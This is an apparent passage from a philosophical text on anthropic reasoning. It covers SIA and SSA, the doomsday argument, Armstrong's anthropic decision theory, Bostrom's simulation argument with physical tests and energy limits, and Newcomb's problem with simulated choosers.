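In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, the astronomer Ćirković argued against inferring a universe's population from its size. He compared two universes. The first is uniform and ten times as wide as the part we can see. The second is a thousand times as wide as that part, but only a millionth of its volume contains galaxies. The second has a million times the volume of the first but the same inhabited volume, so SIA does not favour it for its size. Applying SIA therefore requires knowing how observers are distributed.

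He then restated the story in terms of the number of observers in the region we can see. If that region held a trillion trillion trillion observers, each galaxy would have about 10^25, and each inhabited planetary system about 10^15. Those numbers seem absurd even before anyone searches for the observers. What we know of physics and astronomy can therefore outweigh the philosopher's argument when the extra observers would be nearby. It can't when they would be far outside our view, but a follower of CDT can't affect observers that far away and so has less need to know whether they exist.

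SIA can also favor theories that nobody takes seriously. Ken Olum, who defends SIA, described a crank who believes that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes". SIA favors this theory over its rivals unless its prior probability is less than 1 in 10^(10^100), and it is hard to justify being that confident that the theory is false. Ćirković finds this consequence unacceptable.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* rejects the philosopher's first premise. It multiplies the chance that someone exactly like the reasoner exists by the chance that a random draw would pick her. If there are M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of matching her in every detail, the product is

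(M × ε) × (1/M) = ε

for any M of at least 1. The number of observers cancels, so her existence counts only against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers at all. Both of the physicists' theories guarantee some, so they remain tied.

### The doomsday argument

SSA has an equally awkward consequence, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter noticed in the early 1980s. Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain ten numbered balls or a million, and you draw number 7. The chance of drawing it was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the urn is now 99.999% likely to be the small one. SSA applies the same reasoning to people numbered in order of birth. About 60 billion people have been born so far. If 100 billion people will ever live, the chance of having a given birth rank is one in 10^11. If humanity spreads through the galaxy and reaches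 10^18 people, the chance is one in 10^18. Being born this early therefore favours the short future by ten million to one.

The argument rests on three premises:

- Ann can treat her birth rank like the number on a ball drawn at random.
- People who are not yet born belong in the draw.
- A history with more people was not more likely to contain Ann in the first place.

The last premise does not hold under SIA, which favours the long future by ten million to one before Ann considers her birth rank. This initial weighting exactly cancels the later shift.

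Suppose that the extra thousand civilisations on Many will descend from Ann's, on her own planet and its colonies, so that she can influence them, unlike the distant civilisations. Suppose also that their members will know how late they live. Then only Ann's own civilisation has her evidence under either hypothesis, so SIA leaves the odds even. SSA with everyone in the reference class favours Few by 1,001 to 1, which should make Ann doubt that there will be many people for her to influence.

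*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept much stranger predictions. It describes a device that will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. If survival would make the total population a thousand times larger, SSA raises the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95%. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) gives a case in which Adam and Eve are certain to conceive if they try, and know that a child would lead to billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer passes their cave. Under SSA, Adam can then be nearly certain that the deer will pass, since otherwise he would be among the first two of billions of people.

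Adam seems to influence the deer by making a plan. Bostrom denied that this would be causation, and the interventionist definition supports him. SSA changes what Adam should expect, but it describes no way for a change in his plan to alter the deer's path. Bostrom also held that any method of probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual positions. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* defends its own version of the doomsday argument in a similar way, noting that someone born in Monaco who reasoned as Alice did about Wales would be misled about Monaco's size. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that the trouble is that Adam would be unreasonable to expect the deer, given what he knows, and not that he would turn out to be wrong.

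One can also leave future people out of the reference class. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, hold that a fully developed theory of observation selection effects makes the doomsday argument inconclusive, so one can reject both that argument and SIA. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* calls it parochial to leave people out merely because they come later. It also describes an Adam who doesn't know that he is the first human. He can hardly exclude later people from his reference class, since he may be one of them, and he will still have to revise his opinion when he learns how early he is.

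### Infinitely many observers

Both rules compare numbers of observers, which may be infinite. If space goes on forever and each large region has at least some fixed chance of containing a civilisation, there are infinitely many civilisations and infinitely many people with exactly Ann's evidence. SIA then multiplies the probability of each of her hypotheses by infinity. SSA uses the proportion of observers who have her evidence, which depends on the order in which they are counted. If infinitely many observers have her evidence and infinitely many do not, listing them alternately gives a proportion of one half, while listing one with her evidence for every nine without it gives one tenth, even though both lists eventually include everyone.

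*Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* gives the example of most people's confidence that they live on a planet and are not isolated brains that formed by chance in nearly empty space. In an infinite universe, infinitely many observers of each kind would have the same experiences, so simply counting observers can't justify that confidence.

SIA can fail even when the number of observers is certain to be finite. Suppose there are 2 observers with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of observers and gets a weight of 1 each time. Infinitely many equal weights can't be scaled to add up to 1, so SIA doesn't produce valid probabilities here.

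If space is infinite, a common remedy is to compare densities by counting the observers within a sphere and letting the sphere grow. If Many has 1,001 times as many observers with Ann's evidence in every large region, SIA still favours it by 1,001 to 1. This works only if observers are spread evenly enough for the ratio to converge. The number of agents Ann can influence may be finite in any case, because an event horizon would limit the number of galaxies she could reach.

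### Whether to count observers beyond the horizon

Ćirković doubted that one could deal with an infinite universe without limiting the count of observers to some horizon. In 2001 he distinguished two groups of distant observers that he thought earlier writers had mixed together. Some are outside the observable universe today, and he was willing to count them for the same reason that he counted future people, which is that the basic laws of physics do not single out the present. Others are beyond the event horizon and will never have contact with us. He argued that they might as well live in a separate universe, and that it is unclear whether they should be counted. Many models of inflation also imply that conditions there may be quite different from those here.

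If Ann counts only observers within her event horizon, she excludes the thousand distant civilisations, and SIA leaves Few and Many tied. Ćirković argued that a universe with an event horizon would then have fewer observers who count than a similar one without, so SIA would predict that no horizon exists. He thought the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating refuted this prediction, though the refutation depends on whether dark energy lasts.

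His doubt is a reasonable warning about how little anyone knows of those regions, but causal isolation alone seems a poor reason to exclude people. Rain in New Orleans could be evidence about the air in Shanghai without affecting it. Ann's existence could likewise favour a theory that also predicts observers she will never meet. The boundary would also keep moving, because galaxies pass out of reach every year. Their inhabitants would then be excluded even though nobody had learned anything new about them.

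A follower of CDT who cares only about the effects of her acts can leave this question open, because she cannot affect observers beyond her event horizon, whether or not she counts them. The question may matter to a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) if her choice is evidence about what those observers do.

### Choosing without the disputed probabilities

Armstrong proposes to settle what Beauty should do without first settling what she should believe. Suppose that at each waking a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she follows CDT and SIA, she gives tails two-thirds and considers only the coupon in front of her, so she will pay up to £2/3, or about 67p. If she follows EDT and SSA, she gives tails only one half, but notes that buying now means that after tails she buys twice. At price x, she expects

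½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive below the same £2/3. Her bets therefore don't reveal which probability she accepts.

EDT and SIA each give tails extra weight, so if she follows both, she will pay up to 80p. On Sunday she could see that this was a bad policy, because at 75p a coupon she would gain 50p after tails and lose 75p after heads. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* nevertheless argues for combining EDT with SIA or with a version of SSA.

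In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, Sleeping Beauty uses only the coin's ordinary probability of one half. She picks the policy that would have the best results if every copy whose decision is linked to hers also followed it. The most she should pay for a bet on the coin then depends on what she values.

To include selfish agents, Armstrong uses a variant in which the researchers create people instead of waking one person twice. They create two identical women, Beauty and Snow White, after tails, and only one of them, chosen at random, after heads. A physically selfish person cares only about her own body, so if she is Beauty, she loses nothing in a world with only Snow White. A psychologically selfish person treats whoever exists after heads as herself, but after tails she cares about only one of the two.

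| What she values | Expected value of buying at price x | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| The total gain of all copies | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x | £2/3 |
| The average gain per copy | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £1/2 |
| Herself, if physically selfish | ½(1 − x) − ¼x | £2/3 |
| Herself, if psychologically selfish | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £1/2 |

The altruistic results follow if Beauty sticks to the policy she would have chosen on Sunday. The selfish results also require the principle that agents should decide alike in any two problems with the same linked choices and the same payoffs. Armstrong concedes that a follower of causal decision theory could object to this principle, since neither woman's choice causes the other's.

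The same method applies to Ann. Suppose that each of her counterparts can buy a coupon that pays £1 if Many is true, and that they all choose alike. If she values the total gain, she should pay up to 1,001/1,002 of a pound, because the coupon pays out 1,001 times if Many is true. If she is psychologically selfish, she should pay no more than 50p. Armstrong similarly argues that the presumptuous philosopher's enormous bets make sense if she cares about the total winnings of all her counterparts, but that she should bet at even odds if she is selfish.

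He also reproduces the doomsday argument as a matter of values. Suppose that humanity has an even chance of surviving, and that survival would make the total population ten times larger. An agent who cares about average welfare can choose between a coupon that pays if humanity survives and one that pays on an unrelated coin toss. Although she thinks extinction no more likely than anyone else does, she should value the coin-toss coupon 5.5 times as highly, because it sometimes pays out when there are fewer people to share the gain.

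In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) reaches a similar position by considering belief. She argues that reason never requires anyone to assign a particular probability to being one observer rather than another in the same world, and that such probabilities only encode practical goals. This works well for choices like Beauty's, where the stakes are clear. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether Few or Many is true, because she can use Armstrong's theory to decide how to bet but not to answer that question.

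### Who is linked

Ann's bet of nearly a pound depended on her counterparts choosing as she did. Armstrong uses "linking" to mean any restriction on the decisions two agents could jointly reach, and calls a linking self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to choose in a way that makes it true. Identical agents who believe they will decide alike will do so. If they believed they would decide differently, they would still reason identically and decide alike, so their belief would be false.

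Small differences can break the link between agents' decisions. Suppose each copy of Beauty values the total gain, but has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p extra. Below £2/3 both copies would buy, and above about 72p neither would, so at those prices they can safely assume that they will decide alike. Between the two prices, a copy who made this assumption would buy if she liked the colour and refuse if she didn't, so the assumption could turn out to be false.

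Armstrong leaves open what agents should do when their decisions are only probably linked, and how agents with different aims should divide the gains from acting together. Counting observers doesn't identify the linked ones. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* suggests that a person think of herself as all her copies at once, but she still has to know what makes someone a copy. A distant observer with exactly the same evidence as Ann may still choose differently if her values or reasoning differ from Ann's. To apply Armstrong's theory, Ann needs to know how the others decide, and she can infer very little about that from her own existence.

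## If the agent's world is a simulation

Some of the observers Ann counts may be simulated, and so may Ann. According to the simulation hypothesis, one's whole surroundings are a computation run by someone outside them. If this is true, Ann is causally connected to agents she could not see with any telescope, and some of the people she thinks she can influence may not exist.

### Bostrom's argument

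In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom imagined civilisations with enough computing power to simulate the mental lives of everyone in their own past, in such detail that the simulated people would be conscious. He called these runs ancestor simulations and argued that at least one of three statements is true:

- Nearly every civilisation at our stage dies out before it can run ancestor simulations.
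- Nearly every civilisation that can run them runs few or none.
- Nearly everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that gain the ability, f_I the fraction of those that use it, and N the average number of simulations that each of these users runs. For every history that happens outside a computer, there are then f_P × f_I × N simulated ones on average. If both kinds of history contain equally many people, the simulated share of people at our stage is

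f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

If 1% of all civilisations run simulations, and those run 1,000 each on average, there are an average of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 simulations per civilisation, so the simulated share is 10/11, or about 91%. If they ran a billion each, the share would exceed one half as long as more than one civilisation in a billion ran any.

Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki identified a gap in this reasoning in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). Civilisations that run many simulations might have had unusually few people in their past. If their histories held a tenth of the average number, for example, the share would fall from 10/11 to one half. They proposed two ways to repair the argument.

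Bostrom used an indifference principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to a person's own probability of being simulated. If a fraction x of the people with experiences like hers are simulated, and she has no other evidence about whether she is, she should be x confident that she is. He compared this to a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect. If 40% of people carry it, someone who hasn't been tested should be 40% confident that she carries it. The principle is weaker than the self-sampling assumption (SSA), because it only compares people who cannot tell themselves apart.

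Nobody knows what share of agents like Ann are simulated. If she gives even odds to a world where the share is 10/11 and a world with no simulations, she should be about 45% confident that she is simulated. That rises to about 83% if she accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to worlds with more observers like her.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics could also change the answer. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom imagines a quantum coin toss that decides whether a simulator arises, which would then create 1,000 simulated observers for each unsimulated one. If there is only one world, someone who rejects SIA should be about 50% confident that she is simulated. If the toss creates two branches of equal weight, the simulated observers certainly exist in one of them, and even at half weight they outnumber the unsimulated observers across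 both branches by 500 to 1.

### Doubts about the count

The argument works only if computers can produce conscious experience. Someone who thinks that only living brains can do this will conclude that a simulation contains no observers, however many people it seems to contain, and that her own experience therefore shows she is not in one.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson questioned the indifference principle in *Are You a Sim?* (2003). He considered four readings of it and argued that two are false, that the third doesn't lead to Bostrom's conclusion, and that the fourth does so only with a further assumption that we have no reason to accept.

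Counting minds equally might also be the wrong measure. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls it naive and proposes using algorithmic probability, which gives more weight to whatever a shorter computer program could produce. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) considers weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses. A simulated mind that used a millionth of the energy of a human brain would then count for a millionth as much. A billion such minds would still outweigh one brain by 1,000 to 1, but the 10 to 1 majority in the earlier example would become a minority of 1 to 100,000. Nobody has shown that energy is the right weight, and two people with identical experiences could not notice that one of them counted for less.

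### Who would be connected to whom

If Ann is simulated, she has to add some agents to her list and reconsider others.

| Agents | Can they influence Ann? | Can Ann influence them? |
|---|---|---|
| The simulators | Yes, at any place and time in the simulation | Only through what they read off and what the run costs them |
| Others in the same simulation | Yes, as far as the program's rules allow | Yes, as far as the program's rules allow |
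| People whom the program only sketches in | Only through what the program shows her of them | Only if the program works out a response |
| People in other runs | Only if the simulators carry something across | Only if the simulators carry something across |
| The original person she is modelled on | Yes, if records of that person shaped her | Only if that person is alive and learns the results |

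The speed of light doesn't restrict the simulators, since they can directly change any stored value. They could pause the simulation for a million years between two of Ann's heartbeats without her noticing. They could also connect agents who otherwise couldn't affect each other, for example by copying a signal from Earth into a galaxy beyond our event horizon.

Ann's influence on the simulators may be very small. If they record only the average temperature of the Earth each year, her kindness to Ben will probably make no difference to anything they see. They may even be unable to read the results. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, considers simulators who encrypt the whole computation with a method that lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. The people inside would notice nothing unusual, but if the simulators lost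 the key, they would need an enormous further computation to read what happened.

Such a run still uses resources, which gives its inhabitants another way to affect the simulators. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that a simulated civilisation would use more resources if it began running its own simulations, and that the simulators might therefore end the run when it was about to reach that stage. If they did, the inhabitants' choices would have influenced the simulators, who would have influenced them in return. The simulators might themselves be simulated, in which case the extra resource use could affect several levels of simulators.

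People in the same simulation are connected much as they would be outside one, and a coin toss can still show whether Ben's answers depend on Ann's. But the program may not simulate everyone in full, and some people may have no inner life. Bostrom called these "shadow-people". He also considered simulations of only one mind, and estimated that they would have to outnumber ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them.

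Experiments would not reliably identify people who are simulated in little detail. Ben, like the ambassador whose ministry writes her instructions, might pass the test for an agent while a simulator chose his moves. The past is uncertain too, because the simulation may have started recently, as Bostrom notes. In that case, the dead novelist who influenced Ann would never have lived, and the influence would have come from whoever or whatever wrote the book into the program.

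People in other runs may resemble Ann because the same program produced them, in which case their choices are correlated with hers without any influence between them. If a simulator uses the results of one run to design another, the first run influences the second. Unlike Ann, simulators can also restart her world from a saved state, change one of her choices and let the consequences follow. By comparing the two runs, they could learn exactly whom that choice affects. Some simulators might run her world to predict what she or the person she is modeled on will do, or to influence how people in her position behave.

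### A world that simulates itself

The simulators might be us. Wolpert proves that a universe can simulate itself if a computer with enough memory can work out how the universe changes, and if the universe can contain such a computer. The proof uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain a complete description of itself and compute with it.

The simulation must always run behind the world that contains it. Suppose that by time t the computer had finished describing the universe at time t. The universe consists of the computer's own state, n, and the state of everything else, w. The computer would then have to contain a description of both, so that

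n = ⟨w, n⟩

where the brackets stand for a string of symbols that encodes the two states together. But that string is longer than n alone, so n would have to be longer than itself. The computer can therefore finish describing the universe at time t only at some later time.

In such a universe, someone running the computer would have a counterpart inside it who was running an identical computer, with another counterpart inside that, and so on. According to Wolpert, no experiment could tell any of them which level she was on. Each person's computer controls the whole world of the counterpart inside it, yet they all have the same evidence and make the same choices. Even if they knew everything about the universe, each would still be unsure of her position in it, like the two gods on their mountains.

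### What physics would describe

Any limit Ann discovers by studying her surroundings would be a fact about the program. The speed of light would reflect how quickly the program lets a change in one place affect another, and the event horizon would reflect how it makes space expand. Both would still limit what she could do to other people in the simulation, but neither would have to hold in the simulators' world. The regions beyond her horizon might not be part of the computation.

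Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, imagines conscious creatures in the video game Pac-Man. They could not work out from their surroundings that gravity exists or that space has three dimensions, and they would probably measure energy in the pellets they eat. Even if they guessed that they were in a game, they could not infer the physics of the world in which it was built.

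This creates a difficulty for Bostrom's argument, which relies on physical evidence about computers. In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2013), the philosopher Jonathan Birch objected that the argument trusts our evidence about the physical limits of computation while doubting our evidence about what we are made of, though both come from the same observations. If Ann may trust experiments on how fast a computer could run, it is unclear why she may not trust a scan showing that she has a brain. Birch argued that we have no good reason for this selective doubt, and that two ways of changing the argument to avoid it lose the original conclusion.

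A defender can reply that if Ann is not simulated, her physics describes the real world, and the argument can start from it. If she is simulated, her physics may be wrong about the outer world, but the hypothesis is true anyway. The possible unreliability of her physics is therefore no reason to think she is outside a simulation. But this reply doesn't give her a probability of 10/11, because the numbers in the formula describe civilisations in the outermost world, and she can estimate them only by assuming that her physics applies there. Birch's objection thus weakens the claim that she is probably simulated much more than the claim that she might be.

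### Looking for a grid

Some physicists have tried to test whether our world is a simulation by looking for defects in the program. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists possible signs, such as the limits of a finite grid, rounding errors in the laws of physics, and quantum phenomena that come from shortcuts to save computing power.

*Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) contains the most detailed proposal. Physicists already simulate the force that holds atomic nuclei together by replacing space and time with a grid of points. The simulated regions are a few times wider than a proton. The computation required grows as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the region and b is the distance between grid points, so doubling the width takes 32 times as much computation and halving the spacing takes 64 times as much. Beane and colleagues extrapolated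 the growth of these simulations to regions the size of a cell and then of a person, and asked what the inhabitants of a larger simulation would see.

A grid limits how much energy a particle can have, because a wave can't vary over distances shorter than the grid's spacing. The maximum energy is roughly inversely proportional to that spacing. Astronomers have observed cosmic rays, particles that reach Earth from space, with energies of around 10²⁰ electronvolts. If our universe runs on a cubic grid, the spacing must be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres, a trillionth of the width of a proton.

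On a cubic grid, particles would also travel differently along an edge than along a diagonal. If the spacing were close to the limit, the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays would show a cubic pattern. But cosmic rays at these energies also lose energy by colliding with the microwave background. If the spacing were much smaller, these collisions would remove the most energetic particles before the grid could produce a visible pattern.

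Beane and colleagues assume that the simulators use methods like those of today's physicists but don't correct errors caused by the grid. They acknowledge that physicists already make such corrections, so probably only the earliest simulations would lack them. They add that simulators with finite resources must leave some distance between grid points, so the inhabitants might always be able to detect the grid in principle. But the simulators would have to let them. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that simulators could edit the memory of anyone who noticed an error, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

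Finding no grid is therefore very weak evidence against a simulation. If Ann started at 10/11 and thought that 1% of simulated people would have seen a grid by now, seeing none would lower her probability from 90.9% to 90.8%. Finding a grid would be much more striking, though it wouldn't prove that anyone built the grid. Space itself might have a grid structure, and Beane and colleagues mention that a background field with a preferred direction could also make directions unequal.

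If the evidence did favour a simulation, they think it would be interesting to try to communicate with the simulator, or even to take control of the simulation. They cite a suggestion that a creator could have left a message in the cosmic microwave background. Every civilisation that could read the message would learn about the creator, but the message would not give them a way to reply.

### The energy needed to run one

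Vazza takes a different approach and asks how much energy a simulation would need if the simulators lived under the same laws of physics as we do. He starts from a limit on how much information can fit inside a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

information in bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. For the Earth, this is about 10⁷⁵ bits. Erasing one bit at temperature T uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Even at the temperature of the microwave background, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, erasing that many bits would take about as much energy as converting all the stars in a globular cluster, a dense group of perhaps several hundred thousand stars, entirely into energy. Simulating the visible universe in this much detail would take more energy than the visible universe contains.

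Vazza then considers a coarser simulation of the Earth, with just enough detail to agree with experiments. It must follow very energetic neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet, because the IceCube detector at the South Pole has recorded them. Storing the starting data would take only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. Running the program is much harder, because even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest kind that known physics seems to allow, would take geological ages to simulate one second. Keeping up with real time would require converting more than all the stars in the visible universe into energy.

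His conclusion that the hypothesis is impossible for simulators in a universe like ours depends on several choices a critic can reject. The first formula gives the most information the Earth could hold, which may be far more than a program needs to reproduce what people notice. He accepts that fewer bits might be enough, but thinks it implausible that the number could be several orders of magnitude lower. The program also doesn't need to keep up with real time, because its inhabitants couldn't tell how slowly it was running. And he allows the simulator to invent data to keep astronomers busy. Such a simulator could presumably also invent IceCube's readings without following any neutrino through the Earth.

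In their commentary on the paper, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, Edge and Brown (2026) accept that Vazza shows a universe like ours can't simulate a similar universe, but object that this doesn't address the basic premise of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom himself had ruled out simulating the whole universe in full detail. In his version, the program fills in the surroundings only as far as people examine them. He estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second.

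Vazza also allows that the outer world may differ from ours. He varied six physical constants at random, each across 20 orders of magnitude, and found combinations that would let a civilisation simulate Earth coarsely with a reasonable amount of power. Nobody knows whether intelligent life could develop in those universes. He thinks we cannot test for worlds with entirely different laws. He also finds no obvious physical obstacle to simulating a single person's brain and inventing everything else. His calculation is therefore good evidence against a detailed simulation run in a universe like ours, but Ann cannot use it to rule out simulators in general.

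### Whether any computer could do it

Whether a computer could produce our universe at all is a separate question from how much computation that would take. Wolpert investigates what follows from the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, could work out any measurable property of the universe in advance. If this thesis is true, no experiment could rule out that everything we measure is the output of a program. He doesn't assume the thesis is true of our universe, or that the simulators' world has laws like ours.

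This doesn't conflict with the search for a grid, since an experiment might still find evidence for a simulation. It also doesn't show that simulators exist. The forum post *Computation Without a Simulator* argues that a computation doesn't need anyone to run it, so a universe could follow a computable rule even if no agent exists outside it.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, reach the opposite conclusion, that a simulation of our universe is logically impossible. They rely partly on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that a complete theory of physics therefore needs a way of recognising truth that no algorithm can supply, and that a computer could reproduce only the part of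 physics that follows algorithms.

*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that limits on what people can prove about a universe are not limits on running it. For example, the Game of Life is a simple program that fills or empties the squares of a grid according to how many of their neighbours are full. Any computer can run it, yet no general procedure can determine whether a given pattern will eventually die out. To show that our universe can't be simulated, one would have to show that some physical process must solve such a problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found one that does.

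The reply is convincing, because a simulator only needs to run the program, not prove every truth about it. Even if nature did solve such problems, the argument would exclude only simulators whose computers can't solve them, and a world with different laws might contain computers that can. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) offers the philosophical conjecture that no general method can settle whether our universe is a simulation.

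### Powerful agents who hold back

Simulators are one kind of agent in what Bostrom calls the cosmic host, meaning the agent or agents whose preferences dominate at the scale of everything that exists. The host might also include civilisations that control galaxies, inhabitants of other universes, gods, and superintelligent machines that humans build later. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are so many ways one could.

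These agents differ in how they could be connected to Ann. She and a civilisation beyond her event horizon can't influence each other from now on, however powerful it is. The same is true of a civilisation in a separate universe that has no contact with ours. A simulator or a god could influence her at any time. She can influence a future machine before it exists, by helping or hindering the people who will build it. A high probability that a host exists is therefore only weak evidence about whether any member of it can influence her.

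An agent who can intervene may choose not to. Bostrom suggests that a simulation might lose its purpose if the simulator interfered, and notes that in some religions God holds back to leave room for free will. He compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could give the child a drug that would guarantee it, but refrain out of respect for the child's freedom to choose. The parents still care about the child's decision and are affected by it.

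Such restraint may be temporary. Bostrom mentions religious views on which God shapes a person's fate more directly after death, once she has had enough opportunity to exercise free will. A simulator might similarly wait until an experiment was over before intervening. Ann would then have no incoming influence to observe while her choices mattered most to the simulator.

This makes the host hard to test for, as critics of the idea pointed out in 2026. Apart from the existence of her world, Ann would have the same evidence whether a simulator never intervened or didn't exist. The host's wishes are even harder to determine. Bostrom thinks its members might share norms that humans have reason to respect. For Ann to act on such norms, five conditions would have to hold: the members reason in a way she can understand, they can coordinate, they have stable preferences about distant places, they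 give her some reason to comply, and she can find out what they prefer. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be only about 17%.

A simulator who would intervene only after one particular event is like the hidden agent who answers one signal in a million, and Ann has no good way to guess which event that is.

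## When the agent may be another agent's model of it

Someone who only wants to know what Ann will do next could simulate her for a few minutes as she faces one decision, without simulating a whole civilisation. If the simulation were detailed enough, the simulated Ann would believe she was the real Ann, and her choice would affect what the simulator did to the real Ann. This possibility can change what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends in Newcomb's problem.

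### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed it in print in 1969. Ann sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box whose contents she can't see. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. Ann knows all this, and knows that the predictor is usually right.

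| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice she makes. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) expects R × $1,000,000 from taking one box, and (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking both. She takes one box if R is above 0.5005. If R is 0.9, she expects $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from both. A follower of CDT reasons that the $1,000,000 is already in the opaque box or it isn't, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more either way. In a 2020 survey, 39% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

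### The chooser inside the predictor

The argument for taking both boxes assumes that Ann chooses after the predictor has filled them. But the predictor may have made its forecast by simulating her in front of two simulated boxes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005 and the statistician Radford Neal in 2006 suggested that Ann could not then rule out being the simulation.

If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real opaque box or leave it empty, so taking one box is worth $1 million more to the real Ann. If she is the real Ann, taking one box costs her $1,000. Let c be her credence, or degree of confidence, that she is the simulation. Assuming that she wants the real Ann to have the money either way, the advantage of taking one box is

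c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works out the case in which c is one half. Taking one box is then better by $499,500, even under CDT. The two choices are equally good when c is 1/1,001, so taking one box is better at any credence above about 0.1%.

The simulated Ann chooses before the predictor fills the opaque box, and she controls only what goes into it. The real Ann chooses afterwards and controls only which boxes she takes home, so neither choice has to influence the past. Ann knows how both choosers are connected to the money but not which of them she is, just as the player didn't know whether her room had a camera.

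### A predictor that is right three times in four

The predictor might not simulate Ann every time. Suppose it tosses a fair coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box with probability ½. After tails, it simulates Ann and fills the box only if the simulated Ann takes one box. Ann then finds the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or 75%, if she takes one box, and 25% if she takes both.

This case has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one chooser after heads and two after tails. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives heads a probability of one half and divides the other half between the two choosers after tails. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives each of the three positions a probability of one third.

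| Ann's position | Credence under SSA | Credence under SIA | Effect of taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | Loses $1,000 |
| Real, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | Loses $1,000 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | Gains $1,000,000 |

Her credence that she is the simulation is therefore one quarter under SSA and one third under SIA. For a follower of CDT, the advantage of taking one box is

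SSA: ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250

SIA: ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Both rules favour one box here, but they can disagree if the transparent box holds more. Suppose it holds $400,000. People who take one box still average $750,000, while those who take both average $650,000. A follower of CDT takes one box under SIA, but under SSA she takes both despite the lower average, because ¼ × $1,000,000 is less than ¾ × $400,000.

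SIA matches the averages because it counts every chooser who might be making the decision. With the original $1,000, there are 1.5 choosers on average, and each adds about $332,667 by taking one box. Together they add $499,000, the difference between one-boxers' average of $750,000 and two-boxers' average of $251,000.

### When the predictor runs several simulations

A predictor that can't copy Ann's brain perfectly may run several simulations of her and go by the majority. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers a predictor that runs three. Ann is then the real chooser with probability one quarter. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree. If each of them takes one box with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the advantage of taking one box is

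¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

If Ann is sure that the others will all take one box, p is 1 and they never disagree. Her own choice then can't change the forecast, and she does better to take both. But if every version of her reasoned this way, the opaque box would be empty. She should instead randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 99.983%. At that probability the two choices are equally good, so she has no reason to regret either. The real Ann expects eight cents more than the million she would get if every version of her always took one box. Neal admits that eight cents is underwhelming, but he thinks it refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are in effect one person who must choose alike.

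The formula also allows a much worse outcome. If Ann is sure that all the others will take both boxes, her choice again can't change the forecast, so she takes both too. The real Ann leaves with $1,000, and no version of her could have done better by changing only her own choice.

### Dorothea and her twin

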